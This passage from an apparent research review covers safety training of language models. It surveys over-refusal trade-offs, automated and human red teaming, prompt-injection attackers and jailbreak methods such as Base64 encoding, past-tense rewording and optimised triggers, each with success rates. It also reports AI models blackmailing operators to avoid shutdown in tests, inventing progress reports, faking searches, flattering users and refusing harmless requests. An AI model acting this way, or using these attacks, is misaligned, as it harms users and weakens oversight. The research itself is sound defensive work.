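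In another comparison, adding checked prompts of this kind reduced over-refusal near the political boundary from 53.0% to 4.6% but left it at 13.2% on XSTest. The improvement was local because training on harmless political questions does little to teach a model how to treat the word "kill" in a programming question.

The next table compares several mixtures after 12 passes. The trained models' figures are averages of two runs, in percent. "Near-boundary" means the harmless halves of new political pairs:

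| Training data | Refusal, harmful politics | Over-refusal, near-boundary | Over-refusal, XSTest | Harmful answers, general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | Not given | 2.0 | 26.3 |
| Own refusals only | 83.6 | 63.6 | 70.0 | 0.2 |
| Own refusals and own answers to general harmless prompts | 76.0 | 31.0 | 3.0 | 20.6 |
| Own refusals, SafeChain answers and harmless halves of pairs | 74.8 | 1.8 | 9.0 | 19.0 |

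In these runs, including harmless prompts affected over-refusal more than who wrote the answers to them. The runs in the second and third rows both trained only on the model's own answers, but only one included harmless prompts, and their over-refusal on XSTest differs by 67 points. The refusal-only run also covered more of the difficult harmful prompts, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. In the matched comparisons, changing who wrote the answers to harmless prompts moved over-refusal by 10 to 21 points.

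Once the model had learned to answer harmless requests again, it lost most of its improvement on general safety tests (last column). That improvement had probably come from refusing anything that looked sensitive. ThinkSafe used the same base model and a similar method, but its harmful prompts covered many kinds of harm and it had far more harmless prompts. Its model gave 5.6% harmful answers and 1.2% over-refusals. Developers therefore have to choose both harmful and harmless prompts well.

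Other work has found similar results. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to features of harmful prompts that also occur in harmless ones. Training on harmless prompts chosen to contain those features reduced over-refusal more than general harmless data did, while keeping strong protection against jailbreaks. López-Ávila and colleagues built almost 12,000 harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "shoot" in a question about competitive games. Training on these led to less over-refusal and fewer harmful answers than training on SafeChain's harmless examples. The prompts may not be the only reason, because the model itself had written the answers to them, and a separate classifier, WildGuard, had checked both prompts and answers.

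Training only on harmful prompts does not always make a model refuse everything. SafeSteer used 100 harmful prompts and a teacher that refused nearly all of 805 ordinary instructions, but Li and colleagues found that the student did not learn to do the same. Their training targeted only a small set of tokens in the student's own answers, which may have kept the change narrow. Ordinary instructions are an easier test than XSTest because few of them look dangerous. On XSTest, *PolicyAlign* (2026) found that self-distillation from a teacher with a written safety policy preserved more answers to harmless prompts than the other training methods it tested.

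## Which failures does each kind of data reach?

The prompts in a dataset limit which harmful answers training can correct and affect which harmless requests a model refuses. Coverage, the range of prompts and prefixes in the training data, is separate from who writes the answers. A designer's list of harmful requests covers failures that someone thought of, while sampling the model's own answers finds failures that are frequent on the supplied prompts, including unexpected ones.

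*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) shows how much the prompts matter when the author of the refusals stays the same. Its researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on general instructions plus different kinds of safety data. Some requests were direct, while others disguised the request as a jailbreak. GPT-3.5 wrote a refusal for each direct harmful request, and the researchers reused it for the disguised versions. The results were as follows, in percent:

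| Safety prompts | Direct harmful requests, ASR | Disguised harmful requests, ASR | Disguised harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 0.8 |
| Direct only | 1.9 | 57.5 | 1.2 |
| Disguised only | 20.8 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Both, but only harmful ones | 5.7 | 0.2 | 54.4 |
| Both, harmful and harmless | 3.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

Training on direct requests taught the model to refuse direct requests, but helped much less with disguised ones. The disguised test prompts came from the same generator as the disguised training prompts, so the low figures in the third column show that the model resists one kind of attack well, not that it resists attacks in general.

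### How rare can a failure be before sampling misses it?

If each answer fails with probability p, the chance that n independent answers contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A failure with probability 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 10,000 answers. A model that gives a million answers will produce it about 100 times. A developer needs about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. OPSA's 120,000 training rollouts would contain about 12 such failures if every prompt could cause them. For a failure with probability one in a million, the chance that the rollouts contain at least one would be 11%.

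Two different problems can produce the same average failure rate. A model might give a harmful answer every time to one prompt in 10,000, or once in 10,000 attempts to every prompt. Suppose a developer samples 10,000 answers. With one answer to each of 10,000 prompts, the chance of finding a harmful answer is 63% in either case. With eight answers to each of 1,250 prompts, the chance is still 63% in the second case but only 12% in the first. Reinforcement learning methods that compare several answers to the same prompt cover fewer prompts for the same amount of sampling, so they are more likely to miss the first kind of failure.

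On-policy training can't directly correct behaviour that never appears in its samples, because the update contains no term for it. Behaviour that appears only rarely has a small average effect on training. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a safe answer and 0 for a harmful one, the average push against the harmful answer is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of that answer. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5, and about 2,500 times smaller when p is 1 in 10,000. Training on related prompts may still suppress a rare or absent failure, since it changes the same weights, but the samples can't be used to check whether it has.

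A teacher's token probabilities do little to correct failures that are already rare. If the student gives a compliant opening a probability of 0.0001 and the teacher gives it 0, the difference to correct is only 0.0001. The student will also rarely write that opening, so the teacher will rarely correct what follows it. Refusal demonstrations have a similar weakness. Raising the probability of one refusal mostly lowers the probability of other refusals, because they were much more likely than the harmful answer.

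*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that ordinary rollouts produce very few examples of rare failures to train on. One way to find more is to search for unusual answers to the same prompt. In *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty repeatedly expanded a pool of answers and kept a varied selection. This method found about as many successful jailbreaks as large-scale independent sampling, using 8% to 29% of the computation. When they used the unsafe answers in safety training, the attack success rate fell by 33% more than it did with unsafe answers from independent sampling. Variety among a model's unsafe answers can therefore improve training even when the prompts stay the same.

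### People and models that search for failures

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a model to find its failures. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) released 38,961 attacks by people. The harmful outputs ranged from offensive language to subtler, nonviolent unethical advice, which a list of forbidden topics could easily miss. Models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. People therefore find fewer training prompts for the same effort as models improve, although the remaining failures still matter.

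In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated the search for failures. One language model wrote questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier flagged offensive replies. With no examples to copy, the first model wrote half a million questions, and 3.7% of them drew offensive replies, giving 18,444 failures. The human-written dataset they used for comparison had 2,598 opening questions. If a failure occurs on 1 in 10,000 questions, a set of that size has about a 77% chance of missing it, whereas half a million questions should produce it about 50 times.

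The generated questions also exposed different failures from the ones people found. People had tended to provoke the chatbot, and 36% of their questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of the half million generated questions. The automated search found offensive replies to innocent questions. In further tests, Perez and colleagues found that the chatbot repeated private training data and gave out real hospital phone numbers as its own. They also found that one offensive reply made later ones more likely, which single-question tests can't detect.

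Rewarding the question writer for success made its attacks more effective but less varied. In one version, over 40% of questions got an offensive reply, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". A developer who trained on those questions would have thousands of examples of nearly the same failure.

The classifier's mistakes can also misdirect the search. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), the automated method found many replies that the classifier rated more likely toxic than not, while the human participants found none. But one of those replies politely said that cats can't be friends with humans, and the classifier gave it a 98.7% probability of being toxic. Training against such "failures" could teach a model to avoid harmless answers.

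### Repeated rounds against the updated model

A fixed set of attacks becomes less useful as the model learns to resist them. Developers can search for new attacks after each round of training, as Reflection did for Beam, or train an attacker and a defender together.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, had a single model play both parts:

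1. As the attacker, the model rewrites a harmful request in disguise, or makes a harmless request look suspicious.
2. As the defender, it answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's reasoning.
3. A classifier judges whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the attacker for harmful answers and unnecessary refusals, and the defender for avoiding them.

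The harmless requests prevent the defender from winning by refusing everything. Attacks were 17.8% more diverse than when the attacker trained against a fixed defender and settled on a few patterns. On models that already had ordinary safety training, the method reduced the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 95%, depending on the model and test.

Liu and colleagues also prove that the defender answers every prompt safely if the two sides reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone. The defender can always refuse for a reward of zero, so its average reward at equilibrium can't be negative. If some prompt led to an unsafe answer with a negative reward, the attacker would gain by switching to that prompt, which can't happen at equilibrium. The proof requires an attacker that can choose any prompt and a reward model that judges safety correctly. Real training only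 approximates an equilibrium, and an attacker that rewrites a given list of requests may never try a prompt that leads to an unsafe answer.

OpenAI applied this kind of training at a much larger scale to prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page, email or file are meant to take control of an AI agent. It had already used reinforcement learning to find such attacks on its browser agent (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025). For *GPT‑Red* (2026), it trained a separate attacking model against a varied group of defenders. In scenarios outside its training, the attacker succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human red teamers.

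An early version of the attacker also found a new class of attack that worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. After OpenAI added generated attacks to later models' training, that class worked on GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time. The final attacker's direct injections worked on that model 0.05% of the time. At that rate, 1,000 independent attempts would have a 39% chance of at least one success.

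These rounds resemble DAgger, but DAgger has an expert that can label every situation. Ross and colleagues used a human driver as the expert for a racing game and a near-optimal planner for Super Mario Bros. Red teaming usually has only a judge that marks a complete answer as safe or unsafe. An instructed copy of the model can replace the expert, but it is less reliable.

DAgger's guarantee also assumes that the task stays the same while the learner improves. That holds for driving around a racetrack, but attackers change their prompts when old ones stop working. A low failure rate on all the attacks collected so far therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate on new ones.

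### Prompts from real users

Users attack chatbots in ways that hired testers and dataset designers do not. WildTeaming took 16,854 prompts from public chat logs that had drawn harmful answers from a lightly safety-trained model. Starting from 35 tactics identified by hand, it used GPT-4 to find 105,438 uses of jailbreak tactics in these prompts and grouped them into 5,688 kinds. Samples of 500 prompts from three public safety datasets each contained only 66 to 84 kinds.

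The difference in sample size explains some of this gap, but user prompts also combined more tactics, about six per prompt compared with about two in the safety datasets. *WildTeaming at Scale* then combined the tactics to generate new attacks. Against GPT-4, these had a standard attack success rate (ASR) of 79.9%, compared with 78.6% for PAIR's attacks. When the researchers instead measured success at finding one to five different attacks per request, the averages were 60.1% for the new attacks and 44.9% for PAIR's. The standard ASR counts one working attack as a full success, so it can miss a large difference in coverage.

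Ordinary conversations can reveal failures that don't involve an attack. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had reasoning models examine ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened. These were about twice as likely as other conversations to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. In one, the assistant promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and invented progress reports. In another, it answered an ambiguous request with a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows of the user's data. A list of harmful requests would include neither case. But worsening mood is poorly suited to finding successful misuse, because a user who wanted burglary instructions would be pleased to get them.

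OpenAI has also used real conversations to test models before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues cut each conversation off after a user's message and had a new model write the next answer. Automatic graders then checked the answers for known and new kinds of misbehaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

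The method correctly predicted whether a kind of disallowed content would become more or less frequent in 12 of the 13 cases where the frequency changed by at least half. Tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before were right in seven. The method would also have caught a failure that OpenAI's tests missed before the release of GPT-5.1, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. This is only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common, so it is weak evidence about rarer failures.

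Real conversations also look less like tests than traditional test prompts do. A detector classified about 5% of both the real and the simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of the material from each group of traditional tests. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, sampling its answers to obvious test prompts will miss failures that occur in ordinary use.

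The earlier assistant turns in these conversations came from a previous model, so the new model had to continue text it had not written. This was a minor problem. If the simulated software environment had matched the real one perfectly, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5, but the actual forecast for the calculator behaviour was 21 times too low. Overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it, mainly because many rates had barely changed.

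Outside researchers can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, although the average error rose with it from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Neither source is large enough to catch the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a million conversations will probably not contain a failure that occurs once in ten million. The chance of missing it is about 90%.

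### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Forecasts can extend beyond the failures that a developer has seen. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability that each test prompt would produce a harmful output, instead of recording only whether one answer was harmful. They then studied how the highest probabilities grew with the number of prompts. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. For large n, they assume that

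−log Q(n) = c · n^(−k)

where c and k are positive constants fitted to the ten riskiest test prompts. Suppose Q is 0.001 for one prompt in 100 and 0.01 for one in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies −log Q by two-thirds, so the formula predicts 0.046 for one prompt in 10,000 and 0.13 for one in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 prompts, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes little compute but leaves out other ways to give the same information. The method also relies on later prompts coming from the same distribution as the test prompts, so it does not account for users who adapt their attacks.

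Newer methods estimate the probability of a harmful answer to a known prompt by dividing one very unlikely event into several more likely steps. If a one-in-a-million answer requires six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance of following from the last, a few hundred samples per step can give a rough estimate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) multiplies step probabilities in this way to estimate probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) periodically shift sampling to prefixes where the model's internal activations suggest a failure is more likely. If the software makes ten copies of such a prefix, each copy counts for a tenth as much, which keeps the probability estimate correct.

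Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, distinguish estimating how often rare events happen from exploring what they look like. Safety training needs examples of rare failures more than an estimate of their frequency. In weighted ensemble sampling, the original model writes every token, so the harmful prefixes found this way are ones the model could produce in use, unlike the invented prefixes in recovery examples. A developer could train the model to recover from the sampled prefixes, but would have to choose how much weight to give these failures, since they are far more common in the search results than in ordinary samples.

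## Which training holds up against attacks it has not seen?

Searching for failures adds only the attacks it finds to the training data. How a model responds to other attacks depends on how far its refusals generalise. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse the burglary request, both in plain words and disguised as fiction. Later attempts could differ from that training data in several ways:

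| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| The request | A plain question about stealing a car |
| The wording | The burglary question in the past tense |
| The attack family, or general approach | An encoded question instead of a fictional one |
| The attacker's behaviour | Someone reads each refusal and adjusts the next attempt to this particular model |

The last row can combine with any of the others. An attacker can adapt to a model while using only fictional disguises, so an adaptive attack can still be a familiar kind. Test results are therefore hard to interpret without knowing both what the model trained on and what the attacker could change.

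### Refusals that depend on the wording

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) attributes some of these failures to mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training, so a model can understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse. Claude v1.3, for example, refused a plain question about cutting down a stop sign but answered the same question when it was written in Base64, a standard way to encode data as text. Other attacks in the paper used competing objectives, where following the user's instructions conflicts with refusing. At least one attack worked on each of the 32 prompts taken from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. Wei and colleagues warned that larger models could make the mismatch worse because they understand more forms of text.

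This explanation is about prompts, so it also applies to on-policy training, which generates new answers but not new prompts. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) applied it to combined attacks, hypothesizing that a model may resist each technique separately but not several together.

A change as small as putting a request in the past tense can also get around refusal training. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) rewrote 100 harmful requests as questions about how people had done such things in the past. GPT-4o answered 1% of the direct requests harmfully, but 57% after one rewording and 88% when the researchers allowed 20 attempts. The last figure fell to 65% under a stricter judge. Rewording requests in the future tense worked less well, at 61% with the original judge, which suggests that models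 treat questions about the past as less harmful than questions about the future.

Training against a different type of attack gave little protection against past-tense requests. R2D2, an open model trained to resist optimised strings, answered 98% of these requests harmfully within 20 attempts. o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1, did so for 78%, though many of its answers were less useful to an attacker. If its safety training resembled that of the final o1, it included reinforcement learning on the model's own answers, but this still left it vulnerable to past-tense requests.

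Written refusals did close it once the training prompts included the past tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, all paired with "Sorry, I can't help with that". They mixed these with different amounts of ordinary conversation and tested the model on 50 other requests:

| Share of refusals in the training data | Past-tense ASR | Over-refusal |
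|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The model learned to refuse harmful requests in the past tense without training on its own words or on varied refusals. Its new refusals generalised to other subjects in the past tense, although its original refusals had not generalised from the present tense to the past. The over-refusal test was demanding because its harmless requests covered the same topics as the harmful ones, but refusing 22% of the harmless requests is still a serious drawback for a fix to one kind of wording.

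Putting harmful requests in the past tense still works on some later models. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found that it often worked on open reasoning models, though less often after a little safety training on plain harmful requests. *PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) also used it to get prohibited pictures from recent image generators.

Leading chat models now resist many fixed disguises. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed:

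| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises, including Base64 | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| Persuasion, without feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Adaptive search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |

Encoding a request in Base64 had become a poor way to attack these models, but adaptive search still worked on hundreds of requests per model. Fable 5.1 was the newest of the three and the least resistant to the two attacks that all three faced. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may explain part of that result. The comparison also can't show which kind of safety data works better, because the three models may differ in many other ways.

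### Why a low attack success rate can mislead

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. They adapted their attacks to each defence and used much more computation than typical tests. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

Three of the 12 defences had trained models on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, failed on every HarmBench request. Against MetaSecAlign, a defence against prompt injection, a standard set of fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and an adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. StruQ, another defence against prompt injection, failed in every case tested. Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier work on image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks did not generalise.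 The training that helped kept generating new attacks against the classifier as it learned, but it protected mainly against the kinds of attack it used.

On-policy safety training keeps sampling new answers from the model, but the attacks it trains against can stay fixed. The self-play method of Liu, Jiang and colleagues updates both the attacks and the answers.

An automated attacker's failure is also limited evidence that a model is safe. On a selected group of tests, the automated search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 69% of the time, while human participants found a successful attack in every case. More than 500 people competed, so part of their advantage may come from the number and variety of their attempts. He, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *Fair ASR* that giving every automated attack more tries could change which one looked strongest. Attack success rates from studies with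 different attackers and different numbers of attempts are therefore not directly comparable.

The 12 defences did not include OPSA or the other on-policy methods in this report, so the results do not show that on-policy training fails. They do show that a near-zero attack success rate on fixed attacks is weak evidence that a defence will resist new ones. OPSA resisted prefilling better than ThinkSafe did, but it was less resistant to some adaptive and optimised attacks.

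### Consistency training on fresh answers

The closest test of whether fresh answers help against an adaptive attacker comes from Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*. Their method, OPCT, starts from pairs of prompts that should get the same treatment, such as a plain harmful request and a version disguised as a film script. Training works as follows:

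1. The current model, the student, answers the disguised request.
2. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, reads the plain request followed by the student's answer.
3. For each token of that answer, the software compares the student's probability with the teacher's.
4. The update makes a token less likely if the student favoured it more than the teacher did, and more likely if the student favoured it less.

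Let x be the plain prompt, x̃ the disguised one and y the student's answer. The comparison for token t is

δₜ = log p_S(yₜ | x̃, y₍<t₎) − log p_T(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)

The average of δ over the student's possible next tokens is KL(student‖teacher). Suppose the disguise leads the student to open with "Sure" with probability 0.8 and "I" with probability 0.2. Given the plain request, the teacher assigns these openings probabilities of 0.02 and 0.98. Then δ is 3.7 for "Sure" and −1.6 for "I", so the update makes "Sure" less likely and "I" more likely. The KL divergence is 0.8 × 3.7 − 0.2 × 1.6, or about 2.6.

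OPCT's teacher doesn't need an instruction to refuse, as OPSA's does. It only needs to see the request without its disguise, so OPCT works only if the original model already refuses the plain request. OPCT compares only the probabilities of the tokens the student sampled, whereas OPSA compares the full set of next-token probabilities.

Han and colleagues compared OPCT with SFT on the teacher's stored answers to the plain prompts. For sycophancy and jailbreaks, this use of SFT is called BCT. Both methods learn from the same original model, so the experiment compares training on newly generated answers with training on fixed, self-generated ones. It provides little evidence about training on refusals written by people or other models.

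Exposure bias is a reason to expect training on fresh answers to generalise better. Unlike BCT, OPCT corrects the model after its own compliant openings, as long as the teacher still resists the attack when given those openings. A model trained this way might therefore start complying with a newly disguised request but stop before it finishes.

### Sycophancy and safety warnings

For sycophancy, the plain prompt was a multiple-choice question, and the altered prompt added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The models trained on 14,222 pairs and took a test of 6,000 pairs built from other questions. Each cell in the table gives the share of answers that matched the user's wrong suggestion, then the part of that share caused by the suggestion, in percent:

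| Model | Before training | SFT | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.5 / 10.3 | 12.9 / 6.6 | 8.6 / 2.5 |
| Nemotron-30B | 18.8 / 13.3 | 12.0 / 6.6 | 8.9 / 3.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10.9 / 5.6 | 8.7 / 3.3 | 6.7 / 1.2 |

The second figure is more informative because a model sometimes picks the same wrong option without any suggestion. On average, SFT removed a little under half of the suggestion's effect and OPCT removed about three-quarters. The test questions were new, but training and testing used the same kinds of pressure (opinions, tentative hints and appeals to authority), so this result shows little about unfamiliar kinds.

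OPCT also trained the models on many more answers than SFT did. For Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-30B, SFT used 4,998 different teacher answers, repeating each one for several versions of a question. OPCT sampled four answers to each of the 14,222 altered prompts, or about 57,000 in all. Some of OPCT's advantage may therefore come from more varied answers, which a developer could also include in a fixed dataset.

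The safety-awareness experiment tested larger changes of subject. It used SAGE-Eval, a benchmark of ordinary questions that involve a hidden danger, such as a request for a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old. The teacher received the relevant warning, and the student had to learn to give it unprompted. Training covered subjects such as medicines and chemicals, while the test covered animals, children and outdoor activities. OPCT did better than SFT on two of the three models and about equally well on the third. Han and colleagues claim in their introduction that OPCT did better on all three, but their results section supports this for only two.

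SAGE-Eval counts both refusals and useful warnings as passes. In Han and colleagues' example, the trained model refuses to give the recipe, although the teacher's instructions were to help and include the warning. On harmless questions about similar subjects, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 0.89 to 0.81 after OPCT, while the other two models did at least as well as before. That test counts only one-sentence refusals as failures, so it could miss longer ones.

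### Fixed and adaptive jailbreaks

For jailbreaks, Han and colleagues trained on 100 harmful requests and disguised versions of them, then tested on other requests with the same kinds of disguise. They also trained a separate attacking model, with 7 billion parameters, against each defended model. It could make up to 40 attempts on each of 83 new requests. Each cell gives the ASR before training, after BCT and after OPCT, in percent:

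| Model | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 31.6 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 95 / 16.9 / 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.8 / 4.1 / 0.0 | 100 / 12.0 / 1.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36.2 / 0.0 / 1.1 | 94 / 0.0 / 0.0 |

The fixed attacks barely separate the two methods. The adaptive attacks show a clear advantage for OPCT on both Qwen models, if the figures in the table are right. Han and colleagues give four incompatible accounts of how BCT did against the adaptive attacker:

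| Part of the paper | BCT under adaptive attack |
|---|---|
| Abstract | Defended 87% of the time on average |
| Introduction | Broken on 87% of requests |
| Results section | Broken on 5% on average, including 12% on Qwen3-4B and 4% on Qwen3-8B |
| Detailed results in the appendix | Broken on 16.9%, 12.0% and 0.0%, an average of 9.6% |

The introduction probably turns the abstract's figure for successful defence into one for successful attacks. The appendix is the most credible source, because it gives confidence intervals and its BCT figures correspond to 14, 10 and 0 of the 83 requests. The choice of source matters for Qwen3-8B, because OPCT's advantage is fairly clear if the attack success rate for BCT is 12%, but if it is 4%, the difference is about three successful attacks against one, which could easily be chance.

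This is still a limited test by the standard of Nasr and colleagues. The attacker started from examples of role-play and fictional scenarios, the same kinds of attack that both defences had trained on. Han and colleagues did not test encoded requests, optimised strings or human attackers. With no successes in 83 requests, the 95% confidence interval for this attacker's true success rate still extends to 4.4%.

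The attacker may also have been too weak to learn. It trained with GRPO, and a refusal always scored 0, so most groups of attempts against a model that refuses nearly everything would give the attacker nothing to learn from. Testing the OPCT model with the attacks that worked on the BCT model would help rule this out.

### What the jailbreak training cost

The same models also took tests of science (GPQA), mathematics (MATH-500) and instruction following (IFEval). Each cell gives the three scores in that order, in percent:

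| Model | Before training | BCT | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 40.9 / 89.2 / 84.3 | 39.4 / 87.6 / 45.3 | 43.4 / 88.6 / 68.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.1 / 80.8 / 84.1 | 16.7 / 57.4 / 76.9 | 37.9 / 59.2 / 76.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 62.6 / 90.6 / 74.1 | 3.5 / 6.8 / 10.2 | 57.6 / 88.4 / 62.1 |

BCT made gpt-oss-20b almost useless. The model scored 3.5% on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would score about 25%, which suggests that it had mostly stopped giving usable answers. Han and colleagues report that it refused far too much, though they give no over-refusal rate. Its perfect record against the adaptive attacker is therefore very weak evidence of robustness.

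OPCT preserved much more ability on this model, but losses with OPCT were not always small. With OPCT, Qwen3-8B lost 19 points in science and 22 in mathematics, and Qwen3-4B lost 16 points in instruction following. On Qwen3-8B, OPCT had a clear advantage over BCT only in science.

The two methods also used very different training settings. BCT's learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was ten times OPCT's on all three models. For gpt-oss-20b, BCT made nine passes over the data, compared with five for OPCT. These differences could have caused much of the collapse. In the sycophancy experiments by Irpan and colleagues, BCT with fresh answers lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's general knowledge score by only about one point.

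OPCT also used more data. On Qwen3-4B, it trained on about 14,400 rollouts, while BCT made five passes over 100 stored answers. OPCT's rollouts for the Qwen models also used a higher sampling temperature, which makes unlikely answers more common and may have exposed failures that ordinary sampling would miss. A fairer test would tune both methods for the same loss of ability and give BCT as many varied answers as OPCT had. These results make OPCT the more promising method, but they do not show how much of its advantage comes from sampling during training.

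### Universal triggers and preference training

*Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025) studied universal triggers, optimised strings that can make a model comply with many different requests. It compared open models trained only by fine-tuning with models that also had preference training, by reinforcement learning or DPO.

The fine-tuned models were much easier to attack than the preference-trained ones. After 100 steps of optimisation, triggers had raised the attack success rate by at least 40 percentage points on most fine-tuned models, but not at all on two preference-trained models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β. Triggers found on one model also rarely transferred to the preference-trained models. On fine-tuned models, triggers optimised on 25 requests often worked on new subjects, including hate speech.

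Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama-2-7B on answers that the more robust Llama-2-7B-Chat had written to ordinary user prompts. The resulting model refused plain harmful requests almost as reliably as the preference-trained models, but it remained vulnerable to triggers, so it had not acquired Llama-2-7B-Chat's resistance to attack. The training method may explain this, but so may the training data, because the new model was not trained on all the adversarial prompts used to train Llama-2-7B-Chat.

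The broader comparison has the same weakness, because the preference-trained models came from different developers and several had been through extensive red teaming. Preference training also does not have to be on-policy. DPO can use fixed pairs that other models wrote, and Llama-2-7B-Chat learned partly from a larger model's samples.

Meade and colleagues compared SFT and DPO by training the same 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same Anthropic dataset with each method. The DPO version was just as easy to attack as the SFT version. They suggest the model may have been too small or the data insufficient. Because the DPO version learned from a fixed dataset, even a clear win would have supported preference training, not training on a model's own outputs.

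The trigger results are also weak evidence of resistance to other attacks. They rely mainly on GCG, with up to 24 hours of optimisation per trigger. Nasr and colleagues consider current attacks of this type unreliable. Llama-2-7B-Chat, one of the hardest models to attack with triggers, was still vulnerable to the prefilled answers that Qi and colleagues used.

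## When does data the model would not have produced work better?

A developer who trains only on a model's own samples can choose only among answers the model already gives. Filtering removes the bad answers without improving the acceptable ones. If a model declines to do something harmful but gives poor reasons, it will also learn those reasons when trained on its filtered answers. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, data far from the model's usual output worked better, though sometimes with serious drawbacks.

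### Better reasons for the same decision

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a failure that Anthropic found in its Claude 4 models. In fictional tests, a model acting as an agent with access to email and other software tools learned that its operators planned to shut it down, and it sometimes blackmailed one of them to prevent this. Most of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think the blackmail happened largely because the training didn't cover situations like this one, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including from science fiction about AI. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

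They had Claude invent thousands of similar dilemmas and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on answers in which the assistant behaved well. They also built a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice:

1. Claude invents a situation in which a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight.
2. Claude writes the user's request, then revises it to make it more realistic.
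3. Claude answers under an added instruction to follow its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave.
4. A new instance of Claude compares the answer with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrites it.

The table gives the average misalignment rate on three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime:

| Training prompts | How Claude wrote the answers | Misalignment |
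|---|---|---|
| No extra training | | 22% |
| Dilemmas, about 30 million tokens | Ordinary samples, filtered | 15% |
| Dilemmas, about 30 million tokens | Best added instruction, filtered | About 3% |
| Dilemmas, about 85 million tokens | Added instruction, filtered | About 1% |
| Advice | Added instruction, no final rewrite | 19% |
| Advice, 3 million tokens | Added instruction and final rewrite | About 1% |

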